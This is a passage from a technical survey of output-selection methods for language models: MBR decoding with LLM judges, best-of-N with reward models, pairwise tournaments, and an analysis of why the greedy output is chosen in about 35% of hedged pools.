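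Standard functions for finding a maximum usually return the first of several equal entries. If the greedy output is first in the list, it wins whenever it ties for the top score, which raises the greedy share even though the judge didn't score it higher. Returning the greedy output on a tie can be sensible, since the judge's scores give no reason to replace it, but this should be a deliberate choice. An experiment that measures the judge's preferences should break ties at random.

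Finer scores would prevent many ties. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with the reward model Starling-RM-7B improved the MT-Bench score by 0.34 points over greedy decoding, slightly more than the 0.28 from MBR with Prometheus. They suggest that this may be because a reward model's decimal scores can separate answers that Prometheus rates equally, or because Starling was better at judging chat.

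An LLM judge can produce decimal scores too. Before it writes a score, it assigns a probability $P(k)$ to each possible score $k$. Programs usually keep only the most probable score, but they can use the expected score instead:

$$\bar s=\sum_k k\,P(k)$$

In the tied version of the worked example, A and G both score 4 against B. For A, the judge might assign probability 0.55 to a score of 4 and 0.45 to a score of 5, giving an expected score of 4.45. For G, it might assign 0.9 to a score of 4 and 0.1 to a score of 3, giving 3.9. If the other scores stay the same, A wins.

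*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested expected scores on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The expected score was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges, and the most probable score produced more ties than any other method tested.

For one of those judges, Prometheus-2-7B, the benefit depended on whether it wrote an explanation before scoring. Expected scores raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 66.0% to 75.2% when it scored answers one at a time without an explanation, but only from 64.3% to 64.6% when it wrote an explanation first. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing out one line of reasoning commits the judge to a verdict, so nearly all the probability ends up on one score. Prometheus wrote an explanation in the MBR experiments of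 Wu and colleagues, so using expected scores there would probably have made little difference unless the explanation was also dropped. The accuracy tests also used no pseudo-references, so the gain might differ in MBR.

### Agreement and quality

When the judge scores candidates against pseudo-references, a candidate's average in the MBR table reflects both its agreement with the other samples and the judge's estimate of its quality. Exact-match voting measures only agreement, while a judge without a reference estimates only quality.

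Wu and colleagues' results on AlpacaEval 2.0 give a rough idea of how much agreement and quality each contribute. MBR with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words and doesn't use the user's question, raised the average win rate by 1.3 percentage points over greedy decoding. Prometheus raised it by 1.7 points without references and 3.6 with them. In a separate test on two Llama-3.1 models, Wu and colleagues asked the model itself to pick the most consistent of 30 answers and ignore quality. This gained 2.4 points, compared with 4.9 for MBR with Prometheus. Agreement alone therefore helps, but in both tests a judge that also considered quality gained at least twice as much.

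Agreement alone is less dependable when the samples are poor. When Khairi and colleagues selected answers by shared word fragments, they gained 5.6 points over greedy decoding in English and close to zero in the other languages. Selecting with an LLM judge gained 7.2 points in English and 8.1 in the other languages. The researchers suspect that quality varied too much outside English for the most typical answer to be a good choice.

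The balance between the two matters most when the majority is wrong. Suppose four of five answers give the same wrong date and the fifth gives the right one. Let a judge's score be

$$u=w\,a+(1-w)\,q$$

where $a$ is agreement with the pseudo-reference (5 for the same date, 1 for a different one), $q$ is quality as the judge sees it (5 for the right answer, 2 for a wrong one), and $w$ is the weight on agreement. Without self-comparison, each wrong answer has an average agreement of 4 and scores $2+2w$. The right answer has an average agreement of 1 and scores $5-4w$. It wins only if $w$ is below one half.

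An LLM judge has no such setting, but its instructions affect how it weighs agreement against quality. Telling it that a good answer shares the content and style of an expert reference gives agreement more weight, while a rubric about accuracy and depth gives quality more weight.

Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues use a similarity measure for agreement and a separate reward model to weight each pseudo-reference. If the reward model gives low scores to answers with the wrong date, the four wrong answers lose most of their weight. Under exact match, this works only if each answer is also compared with itself, because the one right answer matches no other. The method depends on the reward model, and the researchers observe that whether best-of-N or MBR does better depends on how good the generating model is relative to the reward model.

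### What averaging can and cannot remove

Wu and colleagues suggest that MBR beats best-of-N partly because averaging reduces the effect of the judge's mistakes. In the worked example, a one-point error in a single score changes a candidate's average by 0.25. In a pool of 30, it would change the average by only about 0.03.

But some mistakes recur in every comparison. Suppose the judge's error has a fixed part, which is the same for a given candidate against every pseudo-reference, and a changing part, which is independent from one comparison to the next. If their standard deviations are $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_e$, the error in an average of $n$ scores has standard deviation

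$$\sqrt{\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}}$$

With $\sigma_b=0.5$ and $\sigma_e=1$, this is 1.12 for one score, 0.71 for four and 0.53 for 29, and it never falls below 0.5. A judge that overrates long answers will overrate a long candidate against every pseudo-reference, so more comparisons won't remove that bias.

Wu and colleagues did not test the smoothing explanation separately. The judge scored each MBR candidate 30 times using pseudo-references, but scored each best-of-N candidate only once, without a reference. MBR's advantage could come from either difference. Having the judge score every candidate 30 times without a reference, with some randomness in its output, would help separate the two effects.

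Soetedjo and colleagues show how a bias in the utility remains after averaging. When they selected translations with the neural metric BLEURT and four pseudo-references, the BLEURT score rose by 5.4 points and BLEU fell by 2.6. With 256 pseudo-references, BLEURT rose by 7.4, but BLEU still fell by 1.4. The fall in BLEU suggests that part of the BLEURT gain reflects the metric's biases, though BLEU is too crude to prove that the translations got worse. They argue that larger pools worsen this problem, but they didn't vary the number of candidates, and adding pseudo-references improved the scores on the other metrics.

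Their remedy is to filter the table before averaging it. After standardising the scores, they split the table $M$ into patterns by singular value decomposition and keep the $k$ strongest:

$$\hat M=U_k\Sigma_kV_k^\top$$

The columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ describe how each pattern affects the candidates and pseudo-references, and $\Sigma_k$ contains the patterns' strengths. When the utility was a neural metric, choosing translations with the filtered table led to better scores on other metrics. Metrics based on word overlap benefited less. The filter should remove odd scores in single cells, but it would probably keep the strong, regular pattern that a judge creates by overrating a candidate against every pseudo-reference.

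Averaging cannot remove errors that most candidates share, even if the judge scores agreement perfectly. Jinnai (2026), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, describes MBR as picking the answer at the centre of the model's own samples. If the model tends to write sentences that are too short, the centre will be too short as well. Jinnai cites a proof that, under mild assumptions, the shortfall in the selected answer's expected utility shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of samples $N$ grows, so halving it takes four times as many samples. But this shortfall is relative to the best answer under the model's own distribution, and that answer may itself be inaccurate.

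Jinnai's speech recognition results fit this. On clear English recordings, greedy decoding with Whisper-large-v3 got 3.6% of the words wrong. MBR reduced this to 3.1% with 4 samples and 2.9% with 16, and it was still 2.9% with 64.

MBR on text must also return one of the sampled answers. Suppose a question has three correct items and each of three samples names a different pair of them. Each item appears in two of the three samples, so a vote on each item would recover the full list, but MBR has to return one of the incomplete answers. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) avoids this by converting answers into sets, numbers or other structures that a program can combine, but there is no practical way to combine free text like this.

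They also show why strong agreement can't prove that an answer is right. Let $R(y)$ be the risk of answer $y$, meaning its average distance from the model's own samples, and let $y^*$ be the single correct answer. Since MBR looks for the lowest risk,

$$\min_y R(y)\le R(y^*)$$

If nine samples out of ten name Sydney as the capital of Australia and one names Canberra, the risk under exact match is 0.1 for Sydney and 0.9 for Canberra. Sydney has the minimum risk even though Canberra is correct, so a low minimum doesn't show that an answer is right. A high minimum is more informative. If ten samples name ten different cities, the minimum is 0.9, and at least nine of them must be wrong. A program can therefore treat a high minimum as a warning, though the warning is less exact with an LLM judge because the scores also reflect quality.

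## Choosing how the judge compares candidates

Besides MBR scoring against pseudo-references, a judge can score each answer alone, choose between two answers, or read the whole pool in one prompt. Choosing between two answers requires a schedule of matches. This can be a round robin, in which the judge compares every pair of candidates, or a knockout, in which the winner of each match goes on to the next round until one answer remains.

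| Format | What the judge reads in each call | Calls for 5 answers | Calls for 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scoring | One answer | 5 | 30 |
| Round robin | Two rival answers | 10 | 435 |
| Knockout | Two rival answers | 4 | 29 |
| One prompt | All the answers | 1 | 1 |
| MBR with a judge | One answer and one pseudo-reference | 25 | 900 |
| MBR with text similarity | Nothing, because a program compares the texts | 0 | 0 |

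The round-robin and knockout counts double if the judge sees every pair in both orders.

### What each format can get wrong

Independent scoring works only if the judge applies the same standard in every call. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that language models lack such a standard and often give high marks to wrong solutions that look plausible. Coarse scores also leave many candidates tied.

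Head-to-head comparison needs no fixed scale and makes differences between two answers easier to notice. But the judge may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, and when both answers are wrong, the winner is wrong too. The judge's preferences can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

Putting all the candidates in one prompt lets the judge compare them at once. The judge then has to avoid mixing up many answers, and a large pool of long answers may not fit in its context window.

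MBR with a judge uses the same pairs of answers as a round robin, but the judge scores one answer against the other as a reference instead of picking the better one. Suppose one of five answers is correct and the other four share a mistake. In a round robin, a judge that can recognise the correct answer will prefer it in all four of its matches. In MBR, the judge compares it with a wrong reference each time and may mark it down for disagreeing. MBR has the advantage when most of the answers are correct but the judge can't tell which ones, because a round robin gives no credit for agreement.

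Text similarity measures agreement alone. It finds the most typical answer, whether or not that answer is any good.

### MBR against independent scoring with the same judge

The main test of MBR against independent scoring is still the one that Wu and colleagues ran on five Llama models, with 30 candidates per prompt. Besides the two Prometheus methods, they tried three text-similarity measures and a rule that returns the longest candidate. These are the win rates, in per cent, on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for answer length:

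| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 14.4 | 19.0 | 22.8 | 34.4 | 42.7 | – |
| Longest candidate | 10.5 | 15.2 | 19.8 | 29.8 | 40.4 | −3.51 |
| Best-of-N, Prometheus | 16.4 | 20.8 | 25.0 | 35.5 | 44.3 | +1.74 |
| MBR, ROUGE-1 | 16.2 | 20.0 | 24.7 | 35.4 | 43.7 | +1.33 |
| MBR, BERTScore | 16.2 | 20.5 | 24.4 | 35.7 | 44.0 | +1.50 |
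| MBR, SFR-Embedder | 12.1 | 16.6 | 22.2 | 32.5 | 42.8 | −1.42 |
| MBR, Prometheus | 17.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 37.9 | 46.0 | +3.62 |

ROUGE-1 and BERTScore came within half a point of best-of-N without using the user's question. SFR-Embedder, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, did worse than greedy decoding. It tended to select longer answers, and Wu and colleagues suspect that such embedding models miss small differences between similar texts. In a further test on two of the Llama models, the embedding model Nomic-Text gained 1.60 points and another, NV-Embed, lost 0.50. Because results vary this much, a similarity measure needs testing before use.

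MBR with Prometheus also selected somewhat longer answers than greedy decoding or best-of-N. Length alone can't explain its gain, since returning the longest candidate lowered the win rate for every model.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on MT-Bench with six judges to check that the result didn't depend on Prometheus-2-7B. The table shows the average gain over greedy decoding, in points out of ten.

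| Judge | Best-of-N | MBR |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | +0.24 | +0.39 |
| JudgeLM-7B | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| JudgeLM-33B | +0.01 | +0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | +0.06 | +0.41 |

MBR beat best-of-N in all 30 combinations of judge and generating model. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, so a difference of 0.1 in one row is weak evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain the same result in every row. MBR also improved with the larger judge in each family, but best-of-N did not always improve. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was a slightly worse independent scorer than the 8B version.

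The human study gives weaker support. Four volunteers compared the Llama-2-70B answers each method selected with greedy ones, on 60 prompts per method. MBR won 18 comparisons, lost 10 and tied the rest, while best-of-N won 13 and lost 11. The two methods rank in the same order as in the automatic results. But if MBR and greedy decoding were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would occur almost one time in five.

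These generating models and judges all date from 2023 and 2024. Wu and colleagues accept that a strong enough judge might do as well without references as with them.

### Reward models as a rival

Wu and colleagues attribute MBR's lead partly to the weakness of LLM judges that score without a reference. A reward model, by contrast, is trained to score single answers on one scale. In their tests, best-of-N with the reward model Starling gained slightly more than MBR with Prometheus-2-7B, but less than MBR with the two strongest judges tested. Best-of-N with Starling required 30 scores per prompt, while MBR required 900 written judgements.

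Khairi and colleagues compared the two approaches on their development prompts, using hedged pools of five. Command A again judged for MBR, and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which then led a public ranking of reward models, scored the answers for best-of-N. The table gives wins minus losses against the greedy output, in percentage points. The per-model figures for other languages are averages over six languages.

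| Selector | English, Aya | English, Qwen3 | English, average | Other, Aya | Other, Qwen3 | Other, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable sample | −7.6 | −7.2 | −7.4 | −6.0 | −3.2 | −4.6 |
| MBR, text similarity | +10.4 | +0.8 | +5.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Best-of-N, reward model | +12.0 | +0.8 | +6.4 | +11.5 | +2.5 | +7.0 |
| MBR, LLM judge | +11.2 | +3.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 | +8.1 | +8.1 |

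On average, the judge did about one point better than the reward model. It did better on answers from Qwen3 8B but worse on answers from Aya Expanse 8B. The standard errors are around 6 points for each model and language, so the experiment doesn't establish that either selector is better overall. The reward model used 5 calls per prompt, compared with the judge's 25.

Khairi and colleagues also tried Command A as an independent scorer but dropped it because its absolute scores were poorly calibrated. Like Wu and colleagues, they found that a trained reward model is a good judge of single answers and a prompted LLM is a poor one, so the two teams disagree less than their recommendations suggest.

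The reward model was also the most dependable selector in the larger pools that Khairi and colleagues tried, which is a reason to prefer it when the pool is large. But a prompted judge that scores answers independently can also keep improving as the pool grows if it has a standard to apply, as it did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A good marking scheme may serve much the same purpose as pseudo-references in MBR.

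### Showing every candidate in one prompt

Khairi and colleagues designed Checklisted One-Pass Selection (CHOPS) to avoid making 25 comparisons. The judge receives the user's prompt and all five answers in one call. It writes a checklist of questions that a good answer to that prompt should satisfy, compares the answers against it, and gives the number of the best answer.

Khairi and colleagues tested the checklist by removing it. Without it, the judge gained 9.0 points over greedy decoding in English and 5.3 in the other languages. With it, the gains were 6.8 and 7.1. The checklist therefore lowered the English result and added only about 1.2 points on average across all seven languages, well within the noise, although the paper calls it essential. It made almost no difference in mathematics, where the criterion is already obvious.

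One-prompt selection without such help can make results worse. In *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a model read three of its own answers and gave the number of the one it judged best. The chosen answers scored below greedy decoding in 5 of 16 combinations of model and task. For example, GPT-4o mini scored 41.1% with greedy decoding and 38.4% with selection on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

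Li and colleagues propose having the model write a new answer from the three instead of choosing one. The merged answers matched or beat greedy decoding in all 16 combinations, and GPT-4o mini reached 42.2% on GPQA. Merging can recover a full list from several incomplete ones, which no selector can do, but the new text may contain new mistakes. Merging can also discard or spoil correct solutions. When Singh and colleagues examined a method that merges answers repeatedly, the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the pool fell at each step.

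*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models choose less accurately as the number of options grows, and tests whether the longer prompt is the cause. Adding up to 7,520 irrelevant tokens barely changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents. On a task based on hospital records, the padding lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points. Longer prompts can therefore reduce accuracy, but the number of options also has an effect of its own.

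### Extra pseudo-references in a stronger language

The second method from Khairi and colleagues, cross-lingual MBR (X-MBR), uses more computation. It adds three answers in another language to the evidence set, so the judge makes 5 × 8 = 40 comparisons.

| Extra pseudo-references | English prompts | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Three in the same language | +10.6 | +9.7 |
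| Three in random languages | +8.8 | +9.5 |
| Three in English | – | +12.9 |
| Three in Chinese | +17.6 | +10.5 |

Khairi and colleagues reason that a model writes better answers in the languages that dominate its training, which gives the judge better references. The gain from adding English references to prompts in other languages fits this explanation. The largest gain fits less well, because it came from adding Chinese references to English prompts, and these models probably don't write better in Chinese than in English. Perhaps a reference in another language helps because the judge can then reward only shared content, not shared wording. Chance may also have contributed, since the English column is based on 250 prompts for each of two models.

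### Two answers side by side

Judges usually identify the better of two answers more accurately when they read both together. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on six benchmarks. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of mostly checkable answers, Gemini-2.5-Flash was right on 61.9% of pairs when it scored the answers separately and 74.8% when it read them together. On RewardBench, its accuracy rose from 80.7% to 93.4%. Qwen3-8B gained between 2.6 and 8.6 points on every benchmark, while the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained on five and stayed level on PPE. Part of the gap may come from ties, since two equal scores don't identify a winner. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found an even larger advantage for direct comparison in chat.

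Singh and colleagues tested whether this accuracy leads to better selection. Each model judged its own solutions to programming and mathematics problems, scoring them from 1 to 10 in both formats. Paired comparison raised the share of problems solved by up to 10% over independent scoring, and it still did better when both methods made the same number of calls. However, each paired call reads two solutions, so paired comparison still processed more text.

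Their method gives clear wins more weight than narrow ones. The weight $w_{ij}$ of a match between solutions $i$ and $j$ is the gap between their two ratings divided by 9, the widest gap that the scale allows. A small minimum weight keeps near-ties from vanishing. A solution's score is its weighted win rate,

$$\mu_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

with $v_{ij}$ equal to 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A solution that wins one match 9 to 3 and loses another 6 to 7 has a weighted win rate of 0.86, compared with 0.5 if both matches counted equally.

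### Tournaments with fewer matches

A round robin among 16 solutions takes 120 matches. Singh and colleagues used 16, 32 or 48 matches. They first gave every solution a minimum number of matches, then paired solutions with similar scores, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. A match between similarly good solutions gives more information about the ranking than one with an obvious winner.

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) and *Mid-Harness* (2026) use a pivot tournament instead. The program arranges the candidates in a ring, and the judge compares neighbours. The best few then become pivots, and the judge compares every other candidate with them. With 20 candidates and three pivots, this takes about 70 matches, while comparing every pair would take 190. For a pool of four, *Mid-Harness* compares all six pairs.

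A knockout is the schedule that needs the fewest comparisons. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) pairs the answers at random, has the judge score both, and sends the higher scorer to the next round. Its weakness is that one bad judgement can eliminate a good candidate. If only one of eight answers is right, and the judge prefers it in 85% of its matches, it survives all three rounds with probability $0.85^3$, or 61%.

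In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) ran knockouts of eight candidates on newer models. In each match, the judge compared two solutions on five aspects, such as logical soundness, with a separate prompt for each, and the majority decided the match. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflicted, the program chose between them at random. For comparison, the same judge used the same five aspects to approve or reject each solution separately. In another knockout, the judge chose the better solution five times per match without being given specific aspects.

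In these results, GPT-5-mini judged answers from GPT-5.2. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and HLE consists of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. The first four columns show the percentage correct. The last shows how good a suggested chess move was, as measured in pawns by a chess engine.

| Selector | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Legal chess moves | Chess move quality |
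|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 | 1.87 |
| Reward model (8B) | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 | 1.67 |
| Separate approval, five aspects | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 | 1.86 |
| Knockout, general question | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 | 1.52 |
| Knockout, five aspects | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 | 1.98 |

The aspect knockout beat separate approval on all five tasks with all three generating models, but the general knockout lost to separate approval in nine of ten combinations. The aspects the judge was asked to consider therefore mattered more than the format. On AIME, adding aspects to the knockout gained 13.3 points, while replacing separate approval with a knockout on the same aspects gained 4.7.

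Separate approval was also a weak version of independent scoring, because five yes-or-no votes allow only six totals and the program broke ties at random. Finer scores might have narrowed the gap. The aspect knockout can use about four times as much input text as separate approval.

Redrawing the bracket changed Guan and Du's results very little. The majority of the five aspect votes went to the correct solution in 78% to 92% of matches against an incorrect one, and most problems had several correct candidates, so eliminating one rarely mattered. The newer work supports paired comparison over independent scoring in reasoning tasks, but it doesn't show whether head-to-head matches beat MBR, because neither Guan and Du nor Singh and colleagues included MBR with an LLM judge in their main comparisons.

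### Matching the format to the task

For questions with a short final answer, the best format depends on how often the model is right. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compared a judge's first choice with majority voting in pools of eight candidates. The judge's choice was 6.0 points more accurate than the vote on questions where fewer than 12.5% of the model's answers were correct, and 7.9 points more accurate where between 12.5% and 62.5% were. Above 62.5%, it was 3.2 points less accurate, because the vote was already reliable. A program can't measure these percentages for a new question, but it can estimate them from similar questions with known answers, or combine the vote with the judge's ranking.

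Head-to-head matches suit mathematics and programming problems where correct solutions may be in the minority and the judge can find the error by comparing two solutions. The judge's prompt should name specific things to check. A round robin is practical for four or five candidates, and a Swiss or pivot schedule makes more sense for larger pools.

MBR with an LLM judge is a better fit for open-ended chat when most samples are sound and no suitable reward model exists. If the model is weak in the user's language, English pseudo-references are worth testing. A reward model is the stronger option for pools of 20 or more candidates if its training covered similar tasks. The 8-billion-parameter reward model in the test by Guan and Du did little better than majority voting on AIME.

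Putting all the candidates in one prompt suits small pools of short answers where speed matters. Text-similarity MBR is a useful baseline because it needs no judge. If a language-model judge can't beat MBR with ROUGE on a sample of real prompts, it adds nothing over picking the candidate most similar to the others.

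## How often the greedy output is selected, and what the figure means

The greedy share is the percentage of prompts on which the selector returns the greedy output. A share near 100% would mean that the extra samples and the judge almost never changed the output. A random choice among five candidates would give 20%.

### The measured share

Khairi and colleagues seem to be the only ones to have published how often the greedy output is selected. They report this only for hedged pools of four samples plus the greedy output, with Command A as the MBR judge. The table shows their figures for m-ArenaHard, with the gain over greedy decoding in the same experiment.

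| Language | Greedy share, Aya (%) | Gain, Aya | Greedy share, Qwen3 (%) | Gain, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 36.0 | +4.0 | 39.2 | +7.2 |
| English | 37.6 | +11.2 | 36.8 | +3.2 |
| French | 36.8 | +1.6 | 35.2 | +3.2 |
| German | 34.8 | +6.4 | 32.0 | +5.2 |
| Japanese | 34.4 | +20.8 | 30.8 | +4.0 |
| Russian | 32.8 | +11.2 | 35.2 | +12.4 |
| Spanish | 38.4 | +4.8 | 36.4 | +16.8 |
| Average | 35.8 | +8.6 | 35.1 | +7.4 |

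A footnote in the paper gives the figure as 35.3%, but the table's overall average is 35.5%. The paper's first version described 35.3% as an average across languages and tasks, so it may include mathematics and translation.

Every share in the table is a whole number of prompts out of 250, which matches the size of the development set. If the judge picked at random, the standard error of each share would be

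$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{250}}\approx 2.5\text{ points}$$

Even the lowest share, 30.8%, is more than four standard errors above 20%, so chance can't explain the excess. The differences between languages are small enough to be sampling error. If the true share were 35% in every language, each measured share would have a standard error of 3.0 points, and the standard deviations across languages are 2.0 points for Aya and 2.9 for Qwen3.

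The judge returned each of the four samples on about 16% of prompts, so the greedy output was 2.2 times as likely to be selected as any one of them. Khairi and colleagues take this as evidence that hedging contributes to the quality of the pool. That doesn't follow, because a selector can return an answer often for reasons that have little to do with quality.

### Why the greedy output is often central

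One such reason is that MBR scores outputs by how well they agree with the samples, and the greedy output tends to agree with them because both consist mostly of probable tokens.

Suppose an answer involves ten independent choices, such as which example to give, and each has two options. The model picks the more likely option with probability 0.75. The greedy output contains the more likely option for all ten choices, so it agrees with a random sample on 7.5 choices on average. Two random samples agree on each choice with probability $0.75^2+0.25^2=0.625$, or on 6.25 of the ten choices on average. The greedy output is therefore more central than a random sample, although sampling would produce that exact combination only 6% of the time. If the utility counted matching choices, the greedy output would have the highest score or tie for it in at least three out of four pools like those of Khairi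 and colleagues.

If the favourite has probability $p$, the greedy output's advantage per choice is

$$p-\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big]=(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is zero when $p=1$, because all the answers are identical, and zero when $p=0.5$, because there is no favourite. It is largest at $p=0.75$. The example shows that agreement alone could produce a share well above 35%, although real answers are not made of ten independent choices.

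There is some evidence that samples cluster. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For models trained on human preferences, all of a model's answers had essentially the same meaning on 40% to 79% of the questions. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary more than their target data on some datasets, so clustering is not guaranteed.

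### When the greedy output is an outlier

The greedy output can also be unlike most of the model's sampled replies. Suppose 30% of a model's replies to a question begin with "Sorry" and refuse to answer. The other 70% answer it, but they begin in many different ways, each with a probability of at most 10%. Greedy decoding starts with "Sorry" because it is the most probable opening, and then refuses.

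Suppose the utility is 5 when two replies are of the same kind and 1 otherwise. The greedy output's expected utility is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2, and an ordinary answer's is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. With enough samples, MBR will choose an ordinary answer.

Jinnai notes that searching for the most probable complete text can produce empty text, repeated tokens or poor writing. An empty reply with a probability of 1% can be the most probable single text if the other 99% is spread over thousands of wordings of a good answer. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that in several cases MBR tends to approach the best answer faster than choosing the most probable text does.

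In the hedged pools of Khairi and colleagues, a random sample must have been more probable than the greedy output on roughly 15% or more of the prompts Aya answered in French. One of their selectors returned the most probable candidate in each pool, so it would have tied with greedy decoding if that candidate had always been the greedy output. Instead, its losses exceeded its wins by 15.2 percentage points on those prompts, so the more probable samples mostly lost. Length is a likely cause, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text, which favours short answers.

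### Whether judges favour probable text

A judge might also prefer the greedy output because its wording is predictable. Researchers usually test for this with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the text's tokens.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared judges with the human voters in Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people chose between two answers. Four of six open models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than the voters did. For those four, the pattern was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Several newer Llama models also responded to perplexity more than people did.

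People may share this preference to some extent. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that human annotators favour answers that have a higher probability under a base model, even among equally correct answers. A judge trained on their choices could learn the same preference.

Other studies agree on the direction of the effect but not its size. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges favored answers they found more probable. Accounting for this reduced their estimated preference for models from their own family by 61%, though the study does not establish whether probability causes the preference. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the judge M-Prometheus-14B chose between answers that were often in different languages. Its preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9%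 to 16% of the variation.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found a weaker preference for predictable text. They had 7-billion-parameter judges from two model families compare short stories, holding length fixed. One judge, the OLMo-2 base model, favoured the more predictable story by about 2.6 percentage points on an average pair. None of the other judges showed a clear preference for predictable stories when asked which was better. Training the judges to be assistants hardly changed this, but made them more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories.

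A lean of that size would barely affect the greedy share. If a judge preferred the greedy output to each sample 52.6% of the time, the odds in its favour would be 1.11 to 1. If each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to these odds, the greedy share is

$$\frac{1.11}{1.11+4}\approx 21.7\%$$

The greedy output's measured selection rate of 35.5% corresponds to odds of 2.2 to 1 over any one sample, or a 69% preference for the greedy output. This calculation is rough because MBR averages several scores, so a small but consistent advantage could decide the winner more often than in a single comparison. The gap in predictability between a greedy output and a sample may also differ from the gap between two stories.

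The greedy output consists of tokens that were probable under Aya or Qwen3, but the bias depends on how probable the text is under Command A. Computing Command A's perplexity for all five candidates would test this explanation directly.

### Ties and list order

If the greedy output is listed first, it can win ties by default, and this alone could explain the measured share. Suppose all five candidates tie on 20% of prompts, and each candidate is equally likely to win on the rest. The greedy share is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 36%, almost exactly the measured figure.

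Ties between only some of the candidates count as well. If $m$ is the number of candidates sharing the top score, and the greedy output scores no better or worse than the others in general, then listing it first gives

$$\text{greedy share}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[m]}{5}$$

An average of 1.8 candidates with the top total is therefore enough for a 36% share. The next table assumes that each candidate's total is independent and equally likely to take any of a fixed number of values.

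| Possible totals | Share if greedy is first (%) | Share if greedy is last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.6 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 31.3 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 25.3 | 15.3 |
| 20 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

With four possible totals, moving the greedy output from last place to first raises its share by 25 percentage points. If the program broke ties at random, the share would be 20% in every row.

Judges tend to use only part of their scale. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judge models have scoring habits, such as a preference for a score of 4. When Khairi and colleagues had an LLM judge score answers one at a time, it gave them all similarly high scores. However, MBR adds up several scores for each candidate, which separates candidates that would otherwise tie. Khairi and colleagues don't report how they broke ties or where the greedy output stood in the list, so ties could explain much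 of the excess over 20% or none of it.

In MBR, list order matters only for ties, because the judge never chooses between candidates. In formats where it does, their order in the prompt can change the verdict. Most of the judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) favoured the first answer, but in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most of the models given four empty options systematically preferred option C. Always listing the greedy output in the same position could therefore raise or lower how often it is selected, depending on the judge.

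### Duplicate answers

On tasks with short answers, several candidates may be identical to the greedy output, so the greedy share depends on whether the program identifies the greedy output by its text or by its position in the candidate list. For example, if the greedy output and three samples read "Paris" and a fourth sample reads "Lyon", MBR chooses "Paris". This always counts as selecting the greedy output if the program compares text, but only one time in four if it compares positions and breaks ties at random.

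Such pools can be common. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests to name one travel destination produced only two places. Jinnai found a more extreme case in the speech recognition model Wav2Vec 2.0, whose random samples matched the greedy output unless the temperature was high enough to damage quality severely. Below that temperature, the greedy share counted by text would be 100% with any selector.

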